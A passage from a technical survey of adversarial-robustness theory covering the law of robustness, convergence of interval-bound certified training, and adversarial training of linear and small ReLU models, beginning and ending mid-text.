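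$$e^{\,N-nd/L^2},$$

which is tiny unless $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/N}$.

The theorem fails without noise. If each label is simply the first coordinate of the input, the function $f(x)=x_1$ fits any number of examples with Lipschitz constant 1, and a linear model with $d$ weights can represent it. Bubeck and Sellke also show that the theorem needs its limit on parameter size for networks with three layers. Greater depth weakens the bound by at most a factor of the square root of the number of layers.

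For random inputs on a sphere, the count $nd$ is essentially the best possible. With high probability the points are at least 1 apart, as long as $n$ is at most polynomial in $d$. Let $g$ be a smooth function that falls from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 1. Then

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^ny_i\,g(\|x-x_i\|)$$

fits every label with a bounded Lipschitz constant, and $n(d+1)$ numbers describe it. It is also a sum of bumps, like the function $f^*$ of Zhang and colleagues. Their bumps, too, are cheap to describe. The width becomes large when one assembles them from small changes to random neurons.

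The law, however, concerns the Lipschitz constant $L$, not the robust loss. A small $L$ implies robustness, because if $f(x_i)=\pm1$ is the correct label, the sign of the output cannot change within a distance of $1/L$ from $x_i$. The converse fails, because a function may be constant on every ball around a training point and very steep between the balls. Even if robustness is obtained through the Lipschitz constant, a radius $\rho$ requires only $L\le1/\rho$. The law's lower bound is then about $nd\rho^2$ parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms, which for $\rho=0.05$ is $nd/400$. Bubeck and Sellke describe the relation between training error, Lipschitz constant and robustness on new inputs as an open problem.

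Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the condition on the input distribution and show that $\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ge\text{const}\cdot\Delta\sqrt{n/N}$ for any inputs in a unit ball. The bound loses the factor $\sqrt d$. Some weakening is unavoidable, because if all the inputs lie on one line, the other $d-1$ dimensions cannot make fitting harder. Wu and colleagues conclude that a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough on general data. Their theorem is consistent with this but does not prove it, because a weaker lower bound does not show that fewer parameters are enough.

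They also prove that the Lipschitz constant is at least of order $\Delta\,n^{1/d}$ for any function, however many parameters it has. In a $d$-dimensional ball, $n$ points cannot all be much further than $n^{-1/d}$ from their nearest neighbours, and noisy labels differ by a constant amount even between neighbours. This bound hardly matters in high dimension, where $n^{1/d}$ is close to 1. With 50,000 points, it is about 224 in two dimensions, 3 in ten and 1.004 in 3,072. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work has extended the law from the squared loss to a family that includes the common classification losses, and has studied classes of functions with bounded weights.

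### One data set may need much less

Neither lower bound gives the size required for a particular training set. Gao and colleagues' theorem applies to a class of functions that can robustly fit every well-separated set with every labelling. If some function robustly fits a single data set, a class containing only that function has VC dimension zero, so VC dimension gives no lower bound in that case. Bubeck and Sellke consider a typical sample, but their bound comes entirely from label noise and applies only if training brings the error below the noise level.

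Comparing the law with real networks therefore takes some guesswork, and Bubeck and Sellke call their own attempt highly speculative. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments on the 60,000 training images of MNIST, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke estimate $nd$ at 1 to 10 million for MNIST, using an effective dimension between 15 and 150 instead of the 784 pixels. For ImageNet, with 14 million photographs, they estimate 10 to 100 billion, well above the 100 million to 1 billion parameters of the robust networks of 2021. Wu and colleagues point instead to CIFAR-10, where about a million parameters are enough to fit 50,000 images robustly. That is 20 parameters per image, although each image has 3,072 values. This is consistent with their own bound, but also with the original law if the effective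 dimension is about 20.

The distance to a robust network near the start also depends on the labels. Suppose that the inputs have unit length and that a unit vector $\bar w$ satisfies $y_i\langle\bar w,x_i\rangle\ge\nu$ for every $i$, with $\nu>\rho$. The linear classifier $\langle\bar w,x\rangle$ then gets every perturbed input right with margin at least $\nu-\rho$, whatever $n$ is. Now take the shallow network of Gao and colleagues, whose output starts at zero, with the smooth activation $\log(1+e^z)$. At a random start, its slope averages one half. Moving each neuron by $a_rR\,\bar w/\sqrt m$ changes the output by about $\tfrac R2\langle\bar w,x\rangle$, so

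$$R=\frac{2\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\nu-\rho}$$

brings the robust logistic loss down to about $\varepsilon$. Neither $n$ nor $\gamma$ appears, and two examples with the same label may even coincide. For $\nu=0.3$, $\rho=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, $R$ is about 37.

Zhang and colleagues' construction does not allow this reduction in network size, because it places a separate bump at every training point even when the labels follow a simple rule. Gao and colleagues leave open whether a similar reduction is possible when the inputs depend on only a few underlying variables.

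## Convergence of certified training with interval bounds

Certified training computes its loss from interval bounds instead of an attack. These bounds vary continuously with the weights, so the loss does not have the jumps that ruled out steady decrease in adversarial training, and gradient flow never increases it. Wang and colleagues could therefore return to the Gram matrix of Du and colleagues, and they proved the first convergence theorem for training with interval bound propagation (IBP). Unlike the clean and adversarial theorems, this one does not guarantee convergence above a certain perturbation radius, however wide the network is.

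### How the bounds pass through the network

Wang and colleagues use the network of Du and colleagues, which has one hidden ReLU layer, standard Gaussian input weights and fixed output weights $a_r=\pm1$. The labels are $\pm1$, and the loss is the logistic loss summed over the examples. An attacker may change each input coordinate by up to $\rho$, so the permitted inputs form a box around $x_i$. All coordinates of the training inputs lie between $\rho$ and 1.

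Over this box, the weighted sum in neuron $r$ takes every value from $w_r^\top x_i-\rho\|w_r\|_1$ to $w_r^\top x_i+\rho\|w_r\|_1$, where $\|w_r\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's weights. It reaches the lower limit at the corner $x_i-\rho\,\mathrm{sign}(w_r)$, where every coordinate has moved against the sign of its weight, and the upper limit at the opposite corner. Applying the ReLU to both limits gives the exact range of that neuron's output.

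Call a neuron helpful for example $i$ if its output weight has the same sign as the label $y_i$, and harmful otherwise. IBP combines the lowest value of every helpful neuron with the highest value of every harmful one:

$$\underline u_i=\frac1{\sqrt m}\Big[\sum_{r\ \text{helpful}}\max(0,\,w_r^\top x_i-\rho\|w_r\|_1)-\sum_{r\ \text{harmful}}\max(0,\,w_r^\top x_i+\rho\|w_r\|_1)\Big].$$

(The published formula lacks the minus sign between the sums.) This certified margin is a lower bound on $y_if(W,x')$ for every $x'$ in the box. If it is positive, the network provably classifies every point in the box correctly.

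As with the function $B$ in the first section, no single input attains the bound, because each neuron uses its own corner of the box. In 784 dimensions, two random helpful neurons use the same corner with probability $2^{-784}$. The proofs for adversarial training need a concrete attacked input, so they do not apply.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure the resulting loss of precision. They define the tightness of the bounds as the width of the smallest box containing all possible outputs, divided by the width of the IBP box. For very small input perturbations and a two-layer ReLU network of width $m$ with random Gaussian weights, tightness is about $\sqrt{\pi/m}$. With output weights of $\pm1$, the same calculation gives $\sqrt{2/m}$, or 1.4% for $m = 10{,}000$. The bounds are loose because they add up the absolute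 values of a perturbation's effects on different neurons, whereas the actual effects have random signs and largely cancel.

### A Gram matrix for certified margins

Let $\hat x_{ir}=x_i-y_ia_r\rho\,\mathrm{sign}(w_r)$ be the corner that neuron $r$ uses for example $i$. The certified margin then looks like an ordinary network output, except that every neuron receives a different input:

$$\underline u_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m y_ia_r\max(0,\,w_r^\top\hat x_{ir}).$$

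Under gradient flow, the margins change according to

$$\frac{d\underline u_i}{dt}=\sum_{j=1}^nH_{ij}\,\big(-\ell'(\underline u_j)\big),\qquad H_{ij}=\frac{y_iy_j}{m}\sum_{r}\hat x_{ir}^\top\hat x_{jr},$$

where the last sum runs over the neurons with $w_r^\top\hat x_{ir}>0$ and $w_r^\top\hat x_{jr}>0$, and $\ell'$ is the slope of the logistic loss. At $\rho=0$ this is the matrix of Du and colleagues, apart from the signs of the labels. As before, $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of its infinite-width average. It now depends on $\rho$ as well as on the data.

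Du and colleagues require that no two inputs be parallel. Wang and colleagues extend this assumption to boxes, so that no input in one box may be parallel to an input in another, even when the two examples have the same label. For images of length 10 with 784 pixels and $\rho=0.04$, a perturbation has length at most 1.12 and changes the image's direction by at most 6.4 degrees, so the assumption holds whenever all images are at least 13 degrees apart.

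The proof that $\lambda_0>0$ repeats Du and colleagues' argument about jumps across hyperplanes, with corners in place of inputs. Wang and colleagues do not mention that the corners depend on the weights. But the corners change only when a weight changes sign, so one can make the argument within a region of weight space where the signs are fixed.

The next step is to keep $H$ stable. If no neuron moves further than $R$, its upper or lower limit changes by at most $(1+\rho)\sqrt d\,R$, so a neuron can switch only if that limit started this close to zero. Bounding the probability of a switch and applying Markov's inequality gives an allowed movement of

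$$R=\frac{c\,p\,\lambda_0}{d^{1.5}n^2},$$

which is smaller than in clean training by a factor of order $d^{1.5}$. The constant $c$ is proportional to the length of the shortest training input.

To bound the probability of a switch, the proof also assumes that $\rho\|w_r\|_1$, half the width of the neuron's interval, is at most $(1+\rho)\sqrt d\,R$. Since $\|w_r\|_1$ is about $0.8d$ at initialisation, $\rho$ must be at most of order $R/\sqrt d$, so this part of the theorem covers only boxes that barely widen the neurons' inputs. The published condition is looser by a factor of about $d$, because the proof uses a tail bound in which $\|w_r\|_1$ hardly grows with $d$.

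### Fitting the data before the neurons move too far

While some example is still uncertified, its margin is zero or negative and the slope of its loss is at least $\tfrac12$ in size. With $\lambda_{\min}(H)\ge\lambda_0/2$, the certified loss $\overline L$, here summed over the examples, then satisfies

$$\frac{d\overline L}{dt}\le-\frac{\lambda_0}2\sum_i\ell'(\underline u_i)^2\le-\frac{\lambda_0}{8}.$$

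The loss cannot fall below zero, so every example must be certified at some moment no later than about $8\overline L(0)/\lambda_0$. After a further time of order $n/\lambda_0$, the summed loss is below $\log2$. Every example then stays certified, because gradient flow never raises the loss.

Wang and colleagues also claim that the loss falls exponentially. Their derivation replaces the squared slope with the slope itself, but the slope of the logistic loss is always less than 1 in size, so this step uses an inequality in the wrong direction. For a single example with constant $H$, the margin grows like $\log t$ and the loss falls only like $1/t$. The theorem itself guarantees only zero training error, which the argument above proves with the same dependence on $n$, $d$ and $m$.

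All of this works only while the neurons stay within $R$ of the start. In the clean proof, the error shrank so fast that the neurons' total movement stayed bounded for ever. For the logistic loss, Wang and colleagues instead bound each neuron's speed by $n/\sqrt m$, so a neuron may have used up its allowance by time $R\sqrt m/n$. Training therefore has to finish before then:

$$\frac{8\,\overline L(0)}{\lambda_0}<\frac{R\sqrt m}{n}=\frac{c\,p\,\lambda_0\sqrt m}{d^{1.5}n^3}.$$

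Each neuron moves more slowly in a wider network, which gives training more time to converge. In clean training the initial loss is of order $n/p$ at any width, so a wide enough network always converges in that time.

### Why more width does not allow a larger radius

For certified training, the initial loss itself grows with the width. At the start, a neuron's weighted sum $z$ is as likely to be positive as negative. For such a $z$ and any $q$, the average of $\max(0,z-q)-\max(0,z+q)$ is exactly $-q$. Half of the neurons are helpful on average, half are harmful, and $q=\rho\|w_r\|_1$ averages $\rho d\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The average certified margin at the start is therefore

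$$\mathbb E\,\underline u_i(0)=-\rho d\sqrt{\frac{m}{2\pi}}.$$

With a width of 10,000, 784 pixels, $\rho=0.04$ and an image of length 10, the certified margin starts near $-1{,}250$, while the ordinary output is of order 7. The worst actual perturbation lowers the output by only about 18 at any width, according to a linear estimate. So almost the whole deficit comes from adding up worst cases that cannot occur together. Quadrupling the width doubles the deficit to about 2,500.

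An example with such a negative margin has a logistic loss of almost exactly the same size. With probability at least $1-p$, Wang and colleagues bound the total initial loss by $c_1n\sqrt m\,d\rho/p+c_2n/p$, up to a constant. Substituting this into the deadline gives

$$\Big(\frac{c'p\,\lambda_0^2}{d^{1.5}n^3}-\frac{c_1nd\rho}{p}\Big)\sqrt m>\frac{c_2n}{p}+c_4.$$

The time available and the time needed both grow as $\sqrt m$. If the bracket is negative, widening the network only makes matters worse. If it is positive, a large enough $m$ satisfies the inequality. Solving for the radius and the width, with constants $C$ and $C'$, gives

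$$\rho<C\,\frac{p^2\lambda_0^2}{d^{2.5}n^4},\qquad m\ge C'\left(\frac{d^{1.5}n^4}{p^2\lambda_0^2-\rho\,d^{2.5}n^4/C}\right)^2.$$

The published theorem differs from these conditions. Its limit on the radius has $n^3$ where the inequality gives $n^4$. Its width bound has an extra factor $p\lambda_0$ in the numerator and a plus sign in the denominator, which would make the required width fall as perturbations grow. Wang and colleagues say the opposite in their text, and their quoted width for $\rho=0$, of order $n^8d^3/(\lambda_0^4p^4)$, agrees with the corrected formula. The bound on the neurons' speed also needs correcting if inputs are longer than 1, since inputs with coordinates up to 1 can have length $\sqrt d$. This correction lowers the permitted radius by a factor of $\sqrt d$ and, for small $\rho$, multiplies the required width by $d$.

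The proof allows only extremely small radii. For 100 images of length 10 with 784 pixels, $\lambda_0$ can hardly exceed 50 at small radii. Even with that value and a failure probability of 0.1, the proof's constants put the radius limit below $10^{-14}$, for pixel values up to 1. Because $\lambda_0$ depends on $\rho$, one also has to check the condition at the radius in question, where a limit computed from the clean Gram matrix need not be valid.

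Much of this smallness comes from crude estimates, but better estimates would not remove the problem. Moving neuron $r$ by a distance $\delta_r$ changes the certified margin by at most $\delta_r(\|x_i\|+\rho\sqrt d)/\sqrt m$. To raise the margin from its average starting value to zero, the neurons must therefore move an average distance of at least

$$\frac{\rho\,d}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(\|x_i\|+\rho\sqrt d)}.$$

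In the example this is about 1.1, or 4% of a neuron's initial length of 28, and it does not shrink as the network gets wider. In lazy training each neuron moves by only about $1/\sqrt m$. With this scaling, certified training at a fixed radius therefore cannot stay lazy at large width, whatever path the weights take. Adapting the regret argument to interval bounds would not help, because no network that close to initialisation has a small certified loss.

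### A test on two handwritten digits

Wang and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST images of the digits 2 and 5. They trained two-layer ReLU networks of different widths for 70 epochs by stochastic gradient descent, with the radius fixed throughout training. At equal width, IBP training always left a higher training error than ordinary training. At $\rho=0.04$, the error was still far from zero at a width of 80,000, the largest that fit in their GPU's memory. At larger radii, networks of width 2,000 and 5,000 ended with errors near 50%, no better than guessing.

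The theorem is compatible with these results but doesn't predict them, since it gives only sufficient conditions and $\rho=0.04$ is more than a trillion times the limit computed above. We also can't tell from a run of 70 epochs whether training has stopped or is just slow. MNIST itself is not the obstacle, since Gowal and colleagues had already trained deeper convolutional networks on all ten digits at radii up to 0.4. At $\rho=0.3$ they verified all but 8.05% of the test images.

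Wang and colleagues suspect that a large radius makes $\lambda_0$ very small, and a rough calculation supports them. In the example above, $\rho\|w_r\|_1$ is about 25, while $w_r^\top x_i$ has a standard deviation of 10. At the start, about 99% of the harmful neurons are therefore active in the bound and about 99% of the helpful ones are not. Two examples with opposite labels then share almost no active neurons, and for two examples with the same label the Gram matrix has an entry of about

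$$\tfrac12\big(x_i^\top x_j+\rho^2d\big).$$

A matrix with exactly these entries has rank at most $d+1$, which is 785 for MNIST. The training set contains about 6,000 images of each digit, so many eigenvalues must be close to zero. Because almost all neurons are permanently on or off, the network's bound loses most of the non-linearity that separates similar inputs in the clean proof.

### Gradual radii and smaller initial weights

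In practice, training rarely starts at the full radius. Gowal and colleagues begin with $\rho=0$ and raise it slowly, which they concluded from their experiments is necessary. They also start with the ordinary loss alone and shift half of the weight to the certified loss during training. Convergence can be sensitive to the schedule. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) reports that on MNIST, with a final radius of 0.4, raising the radius 2.5 times faster stopped the original method from converging. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of $4/255$, the ordinary test error soon dropped to 0.2, but no test image was certified for more than 100 epochs, even with the original schedule.

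Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, trace part of the difficulty to the initial weights. Let $k$ be the number of inputs to each neuron in a layer. Under a standard initialisation, the layer multiplies the average interval width by $\sqrt k/4$, which is about 45 for the largest layer in their experiments. They propose drawing the weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/k$, which makes the factor exactly 1.

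For the two-layer network above, this gives output weights of order $1/m$, the mean-field scaling, instead of the $1/\sqrt m$ used in the kernel proofs. The certified margin at the start is then about $-0.08$ at any width, and the initial loss per example is only slightly above $\log2$. This removes the growing initial loss that prevents the theorem from applying. But the ordinary output also shrinks, to about 0.0006 at width 10,000. As Mao and colleagues point out, rescaling the weights does not change the tightness of the bounds. The neurons still have to move by at least 4% of their initial length, so a convergence proof for this initialisation could not rely on the lazy regime.

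Shi and colleagues also found that IBP training switches off too many neurons. An inactive neuron outputs zero on the whole box and adds nothing to the width of the bounds, so turning neurons off easily reduces the loss. The first gradient steps in the MNIST calculation also mostly push harmful neurons towards zero. If this goes too far, few neurons remain to separate the classes, which may explain why some networks ended up guessing. Shi and colleagues counter this with batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales the inputs to each layer's ReLUs, and with penalties on loose bounds and unbalanced activity. With these changes they reached a verified error of 65.03% on CIFAR-10 at radius $8/255$ in 160 epochs. An earlier method had used 2,000 epochs, 900 of them to raise the radius.

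Successful training makes the bounds much tighter. In Gowal and colleagues' trained MNIST networks at radius 0.3, interval bounds alone gave a verified error of 8.21%, and a solver that needs far more computation gave 8.05%. Mao and colleagues measured the tightness directly in a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. At radius $2/255$ it was 0.803 after IBP training and 0.001 after adversarial training. This is hard to reconcile with lazy training, which would leave the tightness close to its starting value. The tighter bounds came with lower ordinary accuracy, which was 63.0% after IBP training and 81.2% after adversarial training.

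With these remedies, greater width helps. Mao and colleagues trained seven-layer networks at between half and 16 times the standard width, and certified accuracy on the training set rose steadily with width, though by smaller and smaller amounts. On test images, wider networks did better in all but one of their comparisons, usually by less than one percentage point. The failure at width 80,000 occurred in a two-layer network trained at a fixed radius from the start, so it does not show that width is useless in certified training generally.

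### What later theory covers

Wang and colleagues left three extensions to future work: a larger permitted radius, schedules and deeper networks. No later theorem seems to have covered any of them for neural networks. Schedules are perhaps the most natural to try, since they keep the certified loss small at every stage. A proof would have to cover a long sequence of slightly harder problems, over which the neurons move a substantial distance. Depth makes the starting point worse. According to Mao and colleagues, tightness falls exponentially with the number of layers in a random linear network, and they observed the same pattern in experiments with ReLU networks.

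Mao and colleagues prove that, for deep linear networks, reducing the part of the loss caused by perturbations also tends to increase tightness. The result requires tightness to respond mainly to changes in the interval widths rather than in the true output range. It describes the direction of a gradient step and does not establish that training reaches a small certified loss.

*FullCert* (2024) proves a different convergence result, for an attacker who can alter the training data as well as the test inputs. The method tracks all the weights that training could produce from any permitted version of the data. If it could track this set exactly, certified training would converge if and only if ordinary gradient descent converges on every version. With interval bounds, the uncertainty about the weights grows at each step and can itself make training diverge. The analysis assumes a convex loss,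 so it does not address non-convexity, the main difficulty with neural networks.

Although more precise bounds might remove the initial deficit, they have not replaced IBP in practice. Jovanović and colleagues (2022), cited by Mao and colleagues, attribute this to harder optimisation problems. The leading methods combine interval bounds with attacks, as *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes. One of them, SABR, uses an attack to choose a smaller box inside the permitted one and propagates only the smaller box. At a random start, a box a tenth as wide has a tenth of the deficit. But the attack's output can again jump when the weights change slightly, so neither the Gram-matrix proof for IBP nor the regret proof for adversarial training covers the combination.

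Convergence is better established for clean training. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a machine-checked convergence proof for two-layer networks with a smooth activation function, including the step showing that the neurons' weights stay near their initial values. A similar machine-checked proof for certified training would require correcting the theorem's conditions on the radius and width, as well as the faulty step used to derive its exponential rate.

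## Convergence on separable data without large width

The proofs for ordinary and adversarial training use width to make a network almost linear in its weights. A linear classifier is already linear in its weights, so any remaining difficulty in adversarial training comes from the attack. Linearly separable data also allow convergence proofs for some networks of any width.

### The attack on a linear classifier

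A linear classifier predicts the sign of $w^\top x$. If an attacker may change every input coordinate by up to $\rho$, the worst perturbation lowers $y\,w^\top x$ by exactly $\rho\|w\|_1$, as for a single neuron in interval bound propagation. Adversarial logistic regression therefore minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\log\big(1+e^{-y_iw^\top x_i+\rho\|w\|_1}\big).$$

This loss needs no attack algorithm. It is convex and never jumps, but it has a kink wherever a weight is zero.

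Feng and Paudice study gradient descent on this loss, assuming that some linear classifier classifies every perturbed input correctly. The robust maximum-margin direction $u_\rho$ is the unit vector $w$ that maximises the smallest value of $y_iw^\top x_i-\rho\|w\|_1$ over $i$, and the robust margin $\nu_\rho$ is that maximum.

An attack can change the best direction. For example, take the points $(\tfrac12,\tfrac14)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, both with label 1, and $\rho=\tfrac14$. Without an attack, the best direction is $(2,1)/\sqrt5$, with a margin of 0.56. Under attack, its margin falls to 0.22, while $(1,0)$ has a margin of 0.25. A positive second weight $w_2$ adds $w_2/4$ to the first point's margin, but the attack subtracts the same amount, so weight on that coordinate does not increase that margin.

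### The direction of the weights

Li, Fang, Xu and Zhao proved in 2020 that gradient descent on the adversarial loss converges to $u_\rho$ in direction. Their proof requires step sizes that shrink exponentially in $\sqrt d$. For 784 pixels, $e^{-\sqrt d}$ is about $7\times10^{-13}$. Feng and Paudice prove the same for any constant step size, and at a better rate. The distance between $w_t/\|w_t\|$ and $u_\rho$ is of order $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, where the earlier bound was $1/\sqrt{\ln t}$. The component of the weights along $u_\rho$ is at least

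$$\frac1{\nu_\rho}\ln\Big(1+\frac{\alpha\nu_\rho^2}{2}\,t\Big),$$

and the component at right angles to it grows no faster than $\ln\ln t$.

The two points also show that this rate is the best possible. After one step from zero, both weights are positive and stay positive, so the attack subtracts $\tfrac14$ from both coordinates from then on, and gradient descent behaves as if it were training on the fixed inputs $(\tfrac14,0)$ and $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$. Both inputs increase $w_1$, by an amount of order $e^{-w_1/4}$ per step, so $w_1$ grows like $4\ln t$. Only the second input increases $w_2$, by an amount of order $e^{-(w_1+w_2)/4}$, or $e^{-w_2/4}/t$. The sum of $1/t$ over time grows like $\ln t$, so $w_2$ grows like $4\ln\ln t$. The ratio of these leading terms, $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, is 0.19 after a million steps and still 0.12 after $10^{12}$.

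### How fast the loss falls

In this example the first point's loss is about $e^{-w_1/4}$, which falls like $1/t$. Feng and Paudice obtain this rate, up to logarithmic factors, on every fixed data set that satisfies their assumption.

Clean logistic regression can converge faster with large steps. Wu, Bartlett, Telgarsky and Yu proved in 2024 that if the number of steps $T$ is fixed in advance and the step size is proportional to $T$, the final loss is of order $1/T^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

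Adversarial training has no comparable guarantee. For any radius $0<\rho<2$ and any number of steps $T>64/\rho$, Feng and Paudice construct a data set on which, whatever the step size, the loss after $T$ steps exceeds a positive constant that depends only on $\rho$. The loss also rises infinitely often on this kind of data set, as mentioned in the first section.

The data set is a single example with label 1. Its first coordinate is 2, and each of its other $16T^4$ coordinates is $1/(4T^2)$. The attacker can reverse the sign of every small coordinate, so the best weight for each of them is zero. But gradient descent with a constant step size overshoots zero, first on one side and then on the other. The attacker gains $\rho|w_j|$ from every coordinate $j$ whose weight is not zero.

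With $\rho=1$, $T=100$ and $\alpha=1$, the example has 1.6 billion small coordinates of size $1/40{,}000$. Training starts from zero weights with a loss of 0.69. The first step sets the large coordinate's weight to 1 and each small coordinate's weight to $1/80{,}000$. The small coordinates' weights add up to 20,000, and the loss rises to about 20,000. The second step moves each of these weights to almost $-1$ and raises the loss to about 1.6 billion. The third step brings them back near zero, but the loss is still about 100,000.

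Smaller steps reduce the overshoot, but then the useful first weight hardly grows in $T$ steps, and the loss is at least $\log(1+\rho/192)$, about 0.005 for $\rho=1$. With larger steps, the example is still misclassified under attack after $T$ steps, so its loss is above $\log2$.

The lower bound is consistent with the $1/t$ rate. The rate holds for a fixed data set as time goes on, with a constant that depends on the data. For the lower bound, one fixes $T$ first and then chooses a data set that depends on $T$, with a dimension that grows like $T^4$. On any one of these data sets the loss still tends to zero, but it takes many more than $T$ steps to get close. The loss can also keep rising from time to time, as long as the rises become smaller.

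The example's length, $\sqrt5$, and its robust margin, $2-\rho$, are the same for every $T$, so no bound that depends only on these two numbers can hold. But the construction is far from ordinary data. At $\rho=1$ and $T=100$, the attacker can move the example a distance of 40,000, about 18,000 times its length. Even the smallest $T$ that the theorem allows, 33, requires 19 million coordinates. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds in every dimension, but it does not show that adversarial training is slow on images of normal size. The theorem also depends on the coordinate-wise attack. A Euclidean attack adds $\rho\|w\|_2$ instead of $\rho\|w\|_1$, and this term has a kink only where all the weights are zero.

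### Euclidean attacks on random data

In *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) shows that constant step sizes can also cause problems for regression under Euclidean attacks. Training uses a new random example at every step, so the loss is an expected loss over the distribution. The theory covers linear and logistic regression on Gaussian inputs and does not require separable classes. As the dimension $d$ grows, with the number of steps proportional to $d$, the random learning curve approaches a fixed curve given by a system of differential equations.

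Consider least squares with one Gaussian class and labels that are an exact linear function of the input. The attacker increases the size of the residual, the difference between prediction and label, by $\rho\|w\|$. If $\sigma$ is the root-mean-square residual without an attack, the expected adversarial loss is

$$\tfrac12\sigma^2+\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\rho\|w\|\,\sigma+\tfrac12\rho^2\|w\|^2.$$

The middle term is proportional to $\sigma$ rather than $\sigma^2$, so in the full gradient it multiplies the clean gradient by $1+\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\rho\|w\|/\sigma$, which grows without limit as the fit becomes perfect. For small radii the perfect fit is also the best robust solution, so a constant step size that is small enough early in training becomes too large near the end.

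Sabelli proves that no constant step size guarantees steady progress towards the minimiser, whereas a suitable one does in clean regression without label noise. The other terms in the gradient shrink the weights, as a ridge penalty (a multiple of $\|w\|^2$ added to the loss) would. Up to constant factors, the loss evolves as in clean training with a varying step size and ridge penalty. If training converges, it converges to the solution of a ridge regression.

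### Sharpness in deep networks

Work on neural networks usually relates step size to stability through sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction in weight space. Along a direction with curvature $h$, a gradient step with step size $\alpha$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\alpha h$. If $h$ exceeds $2/\alpha$, each step overshoots by more than the last. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that in clean, full-batch training, sharpness tends to rise to about $2/\alpha$ and then oscillate around that value, a regime they called the edge of stability.

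Feng and Paudice repeated the experiment with adversarial training. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, using the squared loss and the one-step attack. Sharpness again rose at first, then oscillated while drifting downwards, sometimes to values far below $2/\alpha$. Euclidean attacks gave the same pattern. When they replaced the attack on the convolutional network with small random perturbations, the sharpness curve looked like that of clean training, so inputs that change at every step do not by themselves explain the decline.

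Their explanation comes from a model with two weights, $p$ and $q$, that predicts $q(p+z)$ for an input $z$. It has one training example, $z=0$ with target 0, and the loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. In clean training the loss is zero whenever $p=0$ or $q=0$, and training ends at $p=0$ with $q\neq0$, where the sharpness is just below $2/\alpha$. If an attacker can shift $z$ by up to $\rho$, only $q=0$ gives zero loss, because otherwise the shift changes the prediction. The sharpness there is $(|p|+\rho)^2$, and training ends with $p$ of order $\sqrt\alpha$. For small steps, and under a technical assumption on the path, the sharpness therefore ends at order $\alpha+\rho^2$. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $\rho=0.1$ that is of order 0.02, compared with about 200 for clean training.

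The robust loss can rise even when sharpness is low. The experiments measured curvature with the attacked inputs held fixed, which leaves out the kinks that appear when the attack changes. On the single-example data set above, this curvature and the loss both tend to zero, but the loss still rises infinitely often.

### How slowly clean training becomes robust

Clean gradient descent can also approach a robust classifier, with no attack in training. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, measure how long this takes for a network with two neurons,

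$$f(x)=\max(0,w_1x+b_1)-\max(0,w_2x+b_2),$$

and the exponential loss $e^{-yf}$. The training points are $-1$ with label $-1$ and $1$ with label 1, as in the example on the line in the first section. The most robust network changes sign at 0 and withstands any perturbation smaller than 1. Gradient descent converges to such a network, but for almost every start that already classifies both points correctly, the gap to the optimal radius shrinks only as $1/\ln t$.

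The reason is a quantity that training hardly changes. Eventually each neuron is active at only one of the two points, and the network changes sign at

$$x^*=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}.$$

Each step then changes $w_1$ and $b_1$ by equal amounts, and $w_2$ and $b_2$ by opposite amounts, so $w_1-b_1$ and $w_2+b_2$ stay constant. As the outputs at the two points become equal in size, the numerator $b_2-b_1$ approaches $B$, half the sum of these two constants. The denominator grows like $\ln t$, so $x^*$ is roughly $B/\ln t$.

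If $B=1$, the boundary takes about $e^{100}$ steps to come within 0.01 of the centre. Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 trials with a standard random initialisation and zero biases. Only 2,368 reached a small loss, and about a tenth of these had $|B| \ge 1$. If a run with $|B| \ge 1$ starts with correct signs, its boundary is initially exactly at the centre because the biases are zero. Training first moves the boundary away and then brings it back very slowly.

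The delay mainly affects the last gains in robustness. By the same rough formula, with $B=1$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the network withstands perturbations of up to 90% of the optimal radius after about 440,000 steps, and up to half of it much sooner. Smorodinsky and colleagues consider it highly improbable that larger networks converge faster, but their theorem covers only this network. They also cite cases in which clean training approaches a classifier that is less robust than it could be.

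### Adversarial training at any width

In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (2023), Mianjy and Arora analyse adversarial training of a network with one hidden layer without a width requirement or the need for the weights to stay near their starting values. The activation function is the leaky ReLU, $\max(cz,z)$, which has slope $c>0$ for negative inputs. The output weights are fixed at $\pm1/\sqrt m$. Each training step uses a new example from a distribution that a unit vector $v$ separates with margin $\nu$, so $y\,v^\top x\ge\nu$ for every example. The attacker can move an input by up to a Euclidean distance $\rho<\nu$.

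The proof adapts an old argument for the perceptron, an early linear classifier. Let $V$ be the weight matrix whose rows are $v/\sqrt m$ for neurons with positive output weights and $-v/\sqrt m$ for the others. Every attacked input $x'$ still satisfies $y\,v^\top x'\ge\nu-\rho$, and every neuron has a slope of at least $c$. Hence

$$y\,\langle\nabla_Wf(W,x'),V\rangle\ \ge\ c(\nu-\rho),$$

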